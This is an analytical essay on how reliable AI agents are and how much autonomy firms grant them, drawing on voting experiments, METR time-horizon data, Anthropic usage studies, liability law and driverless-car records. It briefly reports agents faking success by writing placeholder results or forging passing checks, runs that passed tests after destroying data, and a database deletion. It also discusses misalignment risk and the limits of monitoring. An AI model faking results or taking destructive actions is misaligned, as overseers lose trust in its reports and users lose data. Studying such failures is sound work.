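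Before their main experiment, Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps. It got none of them wrong both times, but a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of 3 in 10,000, or about 300 shared errors in a million steps. In the full run, some steps were much harder for the model than the rest for no apparent reason, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting.

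The software discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens (short chunks of text). Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Without these filters, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two expected if errors were independent. The filters removed some of these double errors, and the researchers think filtering may be essential on long tasks. They also suggest rewording the question for each vote or using different models, but did not test either in the main experiment.

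Shared errors are probably more common on whole tasks than on single moves, since repeated runs of a task in METR's data mostly had the same result. The estimate of 1,024 attempts is an average that holds only if failures are pure chance. A real agent would finish some of these tasks after a few attempts and never finish others, however often it retried. A firm that sees ten failures in a row should probably give the task to a different model or a person.

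### Work without a quick test

Many jobs have no test that a program can run. Two good business plans will not match word for word, so a simple vote that counts identical answers won't work. Another model could group plans that recommend the same thing, but the most common recommendation may just be the most obvious one. Retrying is no easier, since a firm that hires the wrong manager may need a year to find out and can't rerun that year with another candidate.

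More attempts can make the result worse if the judge goes by appearances. An agent that writes 20 reports gives the judge 20 chances to pick one that is persuasive but wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that some agents faked success, for example by writing placeholder results or forging a passing check. They did so most often on open-ended, science-like tasks with no automatic check to expose them.

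A firm can still separate the parts of a job that a program can check. A market report might take a person 40 hours, 30 of them spent gathering figures that software can compare with the original sources. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would get the whole report right half the time. If checks and retries made the figures fully dependable, only the remaining 10 hours of judgement could go wrong, and under a constant hazard rate the agent would succeed 84% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since agents tend to be weaker at judgement than at gathering data. Someone would still have to review the conclusions, but not the figures.

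## How much autonomy firms and users grant

Checks and retries can make a system dependable enough to run unsupervised, but someone still has to decide to let it. The most detailed records of how much autonomy people grant come from coding agents, because their developers can follow whole sessions.

### How long agents run

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by its user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks, or because people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

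The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so better models are unlikely to be the only cause. Anthropic concludes that agents could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". In its own staff's sessions, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

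The overhang is uncertain. A turn may last 45 seconds because the request was small, not because the user was wary. Anthropic contrasts its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours, but acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. At 99% reliability, the horizon would be a few minutes at most on any of the curves compared earlier. A user who needs that reliability and lets the agent work only briefly on its own may therefore be giving it about the right amount of autonomy.

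The drop in interventions is better evidence. People supervised the agent less as it succeeded more, which fits the view that unreliability only delays delegation. However, Claude itself judged which tasks were hard and whether they succeeded, and the staff may also have become better at giving instructions.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used the agent around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting (32% of cases) was to supply missing technical context or a correction. If interruptions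 were independent, a 20-turn session at the 9% rate would have an 85% chance of at least one, so experienced users are still monitoring the agent.

Part of the pattern may arise because people who distrusted the agent gave up, while those who became heavy users had trusted it from the start. The study tracked people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time it was published had averaged about five or more a day. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

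Turning off approval prompts weakens oversight only to the extent that the prompts worked. Testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a user who watches the agent instead of approving each action may lose little oversight. Anthropic has since made auto mode, in which a classifier screens the agent's actions, the default in Claude Code. Users who keep the default settings now grant more autonomy than before, so newer approval figures are hard to compare with older ones.

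Agents also limit their own autonomy. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic trains its models to do this, so the developer partly decides how long an agent runs. It is unclear whether the agent stops at the right moments.

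A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. These figures are evidence of much more use, but not necessarily of more autonomy per session.

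### How risky the actions are

The February study sampled 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. By Claude's estimate, 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% had a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high, but Anthropic cannot see reviews that take place later in a customer's own systems. The 0.8% is less reassuring for long tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that takes 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one. More likely, they are concentrated in a few kinds of work, so many agents take none and some, such as those that send emails, take many.

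People were less involved in complex work. They had at least some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many steps, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may bring the harder tasks.

### Agents in production

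*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of why firms restrict their agents, which Anthropic's data cannot show. It draws on a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of them with deployed agents, and 20 in-depth interviews with teams that run such agents. According to the summary in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents take at most ten steps before a person has to intervene, and 74% depend mainly on people to evaluate their work. Practitioners named reliability as their biggest development challenge and restricted autonomy to keep their systems stable.

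An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 90% chance of finishing ten steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of finishing 105 steps. If accuracy is the only reason for a ten-step limit, we should expect firms to raise the limit about tenfold when agents make a tenth as many errors. Repeating the survey with the same teams would be a good test of whether unreliability only delays autonomy.

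This is the most direct evidence that unreliability restrains autonomy, because the people who set the limits gave unreliability as their reason. But it dates from 2025, and if the 68% refers to the 86 practitioners with deployed agents, its margin of error is about ten percentage points. Some of the agents may also stop within ten steps because their job is short, such as looking up an order and issuing a refund. Pan and colleagues also found that teams get reliability more from the design of the whole system than from better algorithms, so a team could give its agents more autonomy without waiting for a better model.

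### What users worry about

Unreliability is also the most common worry among people who use AI themselves. In December 2025 an AI interviewer talked to 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Asked how AI could develop in ways they would not want, 26.7% mentioned unreliability, ahead of jobs and the economy (22.3%) and the loss of human autonomy (21.9%). Respondents raised 2.3 concerns on average, so unreliability was not the main concern for many who mentioned it. Worry about jobs was the best predictor of respondents' overall attitude to AI.

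Over the whole interview, 37% of respondents complained that unreliability got in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had experienced it themselves. Only 22% praised AI as a help with decisions. Nearly half of the lawyers had run into unreliable output, but lawyers also reported the highest rate of real benefits for their decisions. Knowing that AI makes mistakes evidently did not stop them from using it, presumably because they check what it produces. However, 18% of respondents said that time savings can be illusory, for instance because the answers take so long to verify.

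Everyone in the sample still used Claude, so the study missed people who had given up on it. It also concerned AI in general, so it doesn't show whether somebody who worries about invented citations in a chat would let an agent send emails.

### Whether competition pushes firms too far

If the argument from competition is right, firms will grant autonomy before reliability justifies it. They could do so without being reckless, because rare failures are hard to notice. In the earlier example of a $200 job with a $100,000 loss from each uncaught failure, an unchecked $5 agent that succeeds 99% of the time loses the firm $807 per task on average. But a firm that does 50 of these tasks a year has a 61% chance of getting through the first year without a failure. It then earns $195 per task, while a rival that pays $30 to check each one earns about $165. The rival sees a competitor earning 18%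 more and may conclude that its own checks waste money. Where failures are frequent and small, as with wrong orders at a drive-through, a firm that skips checks finds out much sooner that its agent is unreliable.

AI developers provide the clearest statements of competitive pressure. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic would slow down or pause only if rival labs near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would change who leads but have no wider effect. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. A company that publicly wants to slow down but will not do so alone is in the position the argument describes. However, Anthropic has an interest in presenting a unilateral pause as pointless, and its statement concerns the pace of AI development, of which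 agents' autonomy is only one part.

Some of the pressure to delegate comes from workers. METR ran a study that paid open-source developers $50 an hour to do tasks of their own choosing, some with AI and some without. METR (2026) reported in February that recruiting had become harder because more developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they were withholding some tasks from the study for the same reason. These developers wanted to delegate even without pressure from a competitor, at least when they reviewed the work themselves.

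Other firms held back and apparently lost little. Replit, Klarna and Commonwealth Bank all kept some limits or human staff and still later used AI more widely. The teams in Pan and colleagues' survey restricted their agents and still had them in service. We can't tell from these cases what a rival that granted more autonomy would have earned, and the survey may have missed teams that had already abandoned restricted agents because they were too slow to be useful. A fair test would compare firms in the same market that grant different amounts of autonomy.

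Competition clearly leads firms to use agents more, but it gives them a reason to drop the checks only where checking slows them down and speed decides who wins. This is true of AI development but less true of customer service at a bank.

### Delegation inside Anthropic

Anthropic lets its own agents do a large share of its engineering. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its products and systems, and an engineer typically merges eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes engineers who direct and review the code instead of typing it, and cautions that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. On the hardest and least specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier.

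A failure rate of 24% is acceptable if somebody catches the failures, but eight times as much code leaves less time to check each line. For example, an engineer who used to write code for five hours a day and review colleagues' code for one can review for all six if an agent does the writing. With eight times as much code to review, each line still gets only three-quarters of the review time it used to get. Automatic tests and AI reviewers have to make up the difference.

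In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside estimate of how much all this speeds up research. A small METR team spent eleven weeks on the assessment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team conducted about fifteen interviews with staff and used internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

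In the published measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other ways of analysing the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation.

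Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose where redactions affected its findings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The public therefore has METR's conclusion and a benchmark trend that is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

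### How much review a tenfold speed-up leaves

METR measured the pace of research, not how closely people supervise it. The pace still puts a limit on supervision. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.) Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally,

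progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, doubling this progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

If labour counted for two-thirds in the formula instead of half, the range would be 2.8 to 5.2 times instead of four to nine. If ten is right, people could spend an average of only six minutes, including the time needed to give instructions, on work that used to take them an hour. Ten is far above the ceiling of 3.3 times in the earlier example of checked work, so either people check much faster than in that example or a lot of the work goes ahead without close human review.

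Anthropic was evidently able to delegate a great deal to agents that were not fully dependable, by giving them smaller pieces of work and keeping people in charge of the direction. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it did better than an early version of its predecessor. But it still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

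### Why restraint is uneven

Software engineering made up nearly half of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample. Customer service, sales, finance and the other fields each made up no more than a few percent. If customer service had 4% and firms there halved their use of agents, total use would fall by 2%, which software could offset by growing about 4%. The sample counts actions, and each coding deployment takes many of them, so the imbalance in the number of deployments is smaller.

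Restraint in one field is therefore a poor guide to another. A firm has no quick test to catch a chatbot's bad answer before it annoys a customer, who complains, whereas a programmer can run tests and discard a bad change before anybody else sees it. Anthropic suggests that trust will grow more slowly in fields where verifying the output takes as much expertise as producing it, and names law, medicine and finance as fields where verification may take significant effort. Cancelled customer-service projects are almost no evidence of how much freedom agents will get in software and AI research, where results are easier to check and developers gain more from working faster.

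Easy checks can also mislead, since some of the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined passed their final test after destroying data. In AI research, a subtle flaw in a training run or a safety evaluation could go unnoticed for months and carry over into the next model. Nobody outside the company would be in a position to complain, as a bank's callers are. Agents may therefore get the most freedom in a field where firms easily find ordinary failures but struggle to find the most serious ones.

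### When low risk depends on limited ability

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes use inside the company as more likely to lead to catastrophe than use by customers.

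Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and covered a single document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions.

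Unreliability is part of what limits these models. An agent that loses track of a research project lasting several weeks would probably also lose track of a harmful plan of the same length, and make mistakes that expose it. If developers make agents dependable over such periods, they remove both a commercial obstacle to autonomy and a safety margin. The safety margin could even disappear first, since a harmful act may need to succeed only once, while a firm wants an agent that succeeds nearly every time.

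The remaining protections look weaker. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment. If they did, it thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Those safeguards include reviews of code changes, confined environments and monitoring, though some of the monitoring happens after the agent has acted. They all have to cover more work as research speeds up.

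The limit already shows signs of receding. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at which AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra reads the November assessment as evidence that Anthropic has now passed it.

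If its models' limited ability stops being a good reason for confidence, Anthropic will need better evidence that they have no harmful aims, or monitoring that works even if they do. Otherwise it would have to give its agents less freedom, and it has said it will not accept the resulting slowdown alone. Replit could tighten its agent's permissions after the database deletion, but such trial and error is a poor substitute because it depends on a failure that somebody notices and can undo.

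## Temporary delay or lasting limit

People still withhold a good deal of autonomy from agents, even though agents have improved faster than most forecasters expected. The argument that this restraint will fade is based on a trend in METR's data that is regular enough to give rough dates. The reasons to expect it to last have more to do with accountability, high stakes and the difficulty of checking agents' work.

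### How far 99% trails 50%

Ord points out that when researchers fit Weibull curves to METR's data, *k* stays near 0.6 for old and new models alike. Nearly all the progress came from the curve's other parameter, which lowers the hazard rate by the same factor throughout a task. In other words, the survival curve stretched towards longer tasks and kept its shape. If this continues, the 99% horizon will remain a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and reach any given task length a fixed time later:

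lag = doubling time × log₂(T50/T99)

With a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon is 69 times the 99% horizon. The 99% horizon therefore has to double about 6.1 times to catch up with where the 50% horizon is now. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 22 months. The other curves and higher success rates give longer lags:

| Curve | T50/T99 | Lag at 99% | Lag at 99.9% | Lag at 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
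| Constant hazard | 69 | 22 months | 34 months | 58 months |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 312 | 30 months | 45 months | 75 months |
| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 1,160 | 37 months | 57 months | 96 months |

If the best agents of late 2026 can complete 40-hour tasks 50% of the time, the longest tasks they can complete 99% of the time take somewhere between 2 and 35 minutes. Agents would reach 99% on 40-hour tasks between about October 2028 and January 2030. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would take another 12 to 20 months, so a firm whose requirement stays fixed would eventually get an agent that meets it.

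There are enough data at 80% success for a rough check. The same calculation predicts a lag of 6 months with a constant hazard and 9 or 10 months with the other curves. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 already had a 50% horizon of about five hours in November 2025, so the 50% horizon probably passed three hours a few months earlier. The actual lag was therefore about five to eight months, which is roughly what the calculation predicts, though this is a single comparison between noisy estimates.

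### Why the lag could be longer

The shape of the curve may change. Commenters on the post *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 50% horizon had begun to grow faster than the 80% horizon, after years in which the two moved together. Some of METR's staff suspected noise in the 50% estimates. A similar mismatch in Claude Opus 4.5 puzzled Ord, because the model had an excellent 50% horizon and an average 80% horizon but about the same *k* as other models. If *k* fell from 0.6 to 0.5, the lag at 99% would grow from 37 to 44 months, and at the human value of 0.37 it would be almost five years. People with the same 50% horizon as an agent do better than the agent on very long tasks but worse on very short ones.

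The doubling time may not stay at 3.6 months either. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the fast pace since 2024 to rapid growth in reinforcement learning. Its best guess was that doubling would slow to every seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing power. The latest reported figures show no such slowdown. With a seven-month doubling time, the lags at 99% would be 43, 58 and 71 months. Progress at work may already be slower, since Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

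A more basic problem is that all three curves approach 100% success as tasks get shorter. Suppose that 2% of tasks fail whatever their length, because the instructions are ambiguous or a record is missing. Success could then never exceed 98%, so there would be no task length at which agents succeed 99% of the time. Stretching the curve to cover longer tasks would not remove these failures, although agents could still do so by learning to ask better questions. METR has too few tasks to rule this out, and Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure". The small improvement in consistency that the Princeton researchers found is also a reason for doubt.

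METR's tasks may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that a computer scores all the original tasks, that few penalize a single mistake and that their environments rarely change unless the agent acts. On the messier half of those tasks, no early model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin also thinks METR overestimates how long the tasks take people, partly because its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than its paid testers on problems from the engineers' own code.

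If every human time were too long by the same factor, the lag would not change, because the factor cancels out of T50/T99. But the error may differ between short and long tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, METR's testers spent between a quarter and three-quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The 99% horizon lies among such short tasks. If this overhead makes up half the recorded time on short tasks and almost none of it on longer ones, the lag grows by one doubling time, or 3.6 months.

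Only one of these corrections, the one for failures that persist on even the shortest tasks, turns the delay into a permanent limit. The calculation applies only to work that resembles METR's tasks. Work that depends on judgement has no established doubling time to put into the formula.

### How forecasters have done

In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everybody had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were furthest off. Experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that what those leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

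Most forecasters expected agents to reach an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and agents reached it eight months early. Forecasts were further off in mathematics. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

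The fastest forecasts, however, were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario of very rapid progress. They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised the estimate to about 75%.

This record is a good reason to distrust claims that agents will not manage a particular task for decades, but it is weaker evidence about autonomy. Most forecasters, including Todd, underestimated what AI could do but correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Either a temporary delay or a lasting limit would produce this pattern.

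### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the researchers behind the Princeton study, offer an explanation for the gap between ability and use. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the economy over decades. After a method is invented, someone has to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous.

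They also expect people to stay in control. As machines take over more tasks, a growing share of human work would be specifying what AI systems should do and monitoring them. Poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to make business sense. Their view combines a long delay in adoption with something closer to a lasting limit on autonomy.

Scott Alexander and members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replied in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025). They argued that language models were already spreading unusually fast, even among doctors, lawyers and government officials, and that many people used chatbots without waiting for their organisation to change. They also doubted that people could keep control of systems far more capable than themselves.

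The reply is convincing about use but less so about autonomy, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for possible diagnoses still decides on the treatment. But the comparison with electricity does not fit AI companies well. Anthropic's engineers did not need decades to reorganise their work around agents, and they had the expertise to fix whatever went wrong. Diffusion could therefore be slow in most of the economy but fast in the few firms where autonomy matters most for AI development.

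Later in 2025, writers from both camps published a list of points they agreed on. They thought AI systems might keep failing at mundane tasks even after models had mastered most benchmarks, and that nobody should put such systems in charge of important decisions or critical infrastructure. Their agreement shows that people can support withholding autonomy without expecting slow progress.

### Work with no cheap test

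An agent might become excellent at a job such as choosing sites for new shops, but nobody could show it without a quick, inexpensive test.

Suppose a chain opens 20 shops a year and needs two years to see whether each was a good choice. To be 95% confident that an agent chooses badly less than 5% of the time, the chain needs about 60 good choices in a row. Making those choices takes three years, and seeing how the last ones turned out takes another two. By then time horizons would have doubled almost 17 times at the current rate, and the agent that made the choices would be long obsolete.

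But human managers have rarely passed such a test either. Firms let them choose sites because they have relevant experience, can explain their reasons and may lose their jobs if they do badly. So the lack of an easy test doesn't prevent delegation in general. If managers choose badly 30% of the time, an agent does not need a 95% success rate to be useful. The chain could also test new agents on old decisions, as long as the results were not in their training data. These tests would be imperfect, because nobody knows how the rejected sites would have done.

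METR's ratings of AI-designed evaluations suggest that agents are improving at judgement too, though from a low level. Kapoor, quoted by Newsroom America, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and said much more work was needed to understand their performance on them. The argument for a lasting limit seems strongest for decisions that are rare, slow to play out and unlike earlier ones, such as whether to merge with a competitor.

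### Who answers for the losses

A firm can dismiss a careless manager and a court can fine a negligent director, but punishing an AI agent compensates nobody. On this argument, a person must remain responsible no matter how reliable agents become.

Responsibility does not require a person to approve each action, though. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake although no employee had reviewed the answer. Since January 2026, a California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence, but only for harm to individuals. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI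 liability in 2025.

These rules decide which firm pays for a loss and leave that firm free to use agents without supervision. They still encourage caution, because a firm that bears the whole loss needs an agent to be more reliable before replacing a person with it.

A small firm also needs insurance against losses it could not survive. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. Other insurers, including Munich Re, sell cover for AI failures, so firms may be able to buy separate cover for what their ordinary policies exclude.

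Insurers have trouble setting prices because they have seen so few losses. This is true even of driverless cars, which have a far longer record than office agents. *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, an American association of insurers, wants credible claims data before insurers price automated miles differently from human ones. The data would have to cover how often losses occur, what causes them and how much they cost.

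The effect of this uncertainty may be modest. Suppose an agent fails in 3 of every 10,000 tasks and each failure loses $100,000. The expected loss is $30 per task, the same as the price of a check in the earlier example. If an insurer charges double because it is unsure of the risk, the firm will keep paying for the check until the failure rate halves, which takes between 3.6 and 6 months of progress on the three curves. The effect would be much larger if insurers refused to cover agents at any price. The history of cyber insurance is somewhat encouraging, because insurers excluded data breaches from many general policies in the 2010s and then sold separate cover for them.

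Laws that require human involvement come closer to a lasting limit. The EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. They must also be aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

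Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did so mainly because the technical standards were late, not because of how reliable agents were.

Even once fully in force, the oversight rules would not require a person to approve every decision. The Act requires separate confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In other cases, a person who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough. Most coding agents are not high-risk under the Act.

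An older EU data protection rule goes further. Since 2018, it has given people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for consent, some contracts and specific laws. The right does not depend on the system's error rate, so it would apply even to a flawless agent. This makes it a clear example of a lasting limit that unreliability does not explain, although lawmakers could repeal it.

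### Rare failures and rising stakes

The more a failure costs, the more reliable an agent has to be before a firm can stop checking its work. In the earlier example, where an uncaught failure loses $100,000, a $30 check stops being worthwhile once the agent is 99.97% reliable. If a failure loses $10 million, the threshold rises to 99.9997%, or about three failures in a million tasks. To show that an agent had reached it, the firm would need to check about a million tasks in a row without finding a failure, which would cost $30 million. Few firms will ever have a million comparable tasks, so they may keep checking even if the agent is reliable enough.

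According to the lag calculation, raising the stakes tenfold requires roughly one more nine of reliability, which takes 12 to 20 months at the current pace. Agents therefore catch up if the stakes of a job stay the same, and fall further behind only where people raise the stakes more than tenfold in that time. A firm could do this for a while, for example by letting an agent that handled $1,000 orders negotiate $1 million contracts, but few kinds of work allow the stakes to keep rising that fast for long.

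Failures shared by many copies of an agent are harder to eliminate as agents improve. If 10,000 copies each handle a $1,000 payment, one hidden fault could lose $10 million in an afternoon. A record of successful payments gives little warning, because every copy may work perfectly until they all receive the same unusual input. A firm can limit the damage by capping the total that agents may pay in an hour or by releasing new versions gradually. Such caps cost little compared with the losses they prevent, so firms may reasonably keep them however reliable their agents become. A lasting limit therefore seems likely for high-stakes work, although it restricts the size of an agent's actions more than the number of tasks it does alone.

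### Harder tasks as agents improve

People could also keep seeing failures because they keep giving agents harder work. Suppose a firm always assigns the longest tasks that its agent can do 80% of the time. If the agent's 50% horizon is 10 hours, the log-logistic curve implies that those tasks take people about 1.8 hours. Thirty months later, if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the firm would assign tasks that take people about 570 hours, or 14 working weeks. The agent would still fail a fifth of its assigned tasks, even though it could now complete more than 99.7% of the 1.8-hour tasks.

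The firm's managers might accurately say that one task in five still goes wrong, even though agents have become far more dependable on the old work. The argument therefore doesn't establish a lasting limit on any particular task, but it explains why firms may always have to check a large part of what agents do. The failures could also do more damage, since a failed 14-week project wastes more work than a failed task that took an afternoon.

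Longer tasks may not always be harder for agents. Cotra argues that a project of several months usually breaks into shorter pieces, whereas debugging a single fault does not. If so, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make continuous progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if only the planning takes that long, a person could do it and leave the rest to agents.

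### The precedent of driverless cars

Driverless cars have already had a long delay. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to have access to them within five years. Ford promised in 2016 to have a car without a steering wheel in commercial service by 2021, and Elon Musk predicted in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. None of this happened on time. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. California suspended the driverless permits of General Motors' subsidiary Cruise in 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis a year later.

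These failures were not proof of a lasting limit. Google's project, which began in 2009 and became Waymo, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that it operates in 15 American cities. Waymo calculates that, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

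Those are the company's own figures, but independent researchers also found a large difference. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas and years. Driverless operators must report even trivial bumps, which many human drivers never report to the police. The researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Only 22% of the crashes involving automated vehicles clearly or possibly met that standard.

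Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's advantage was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco. A single success rate can hide such differences between cities, as it does between office jobs.

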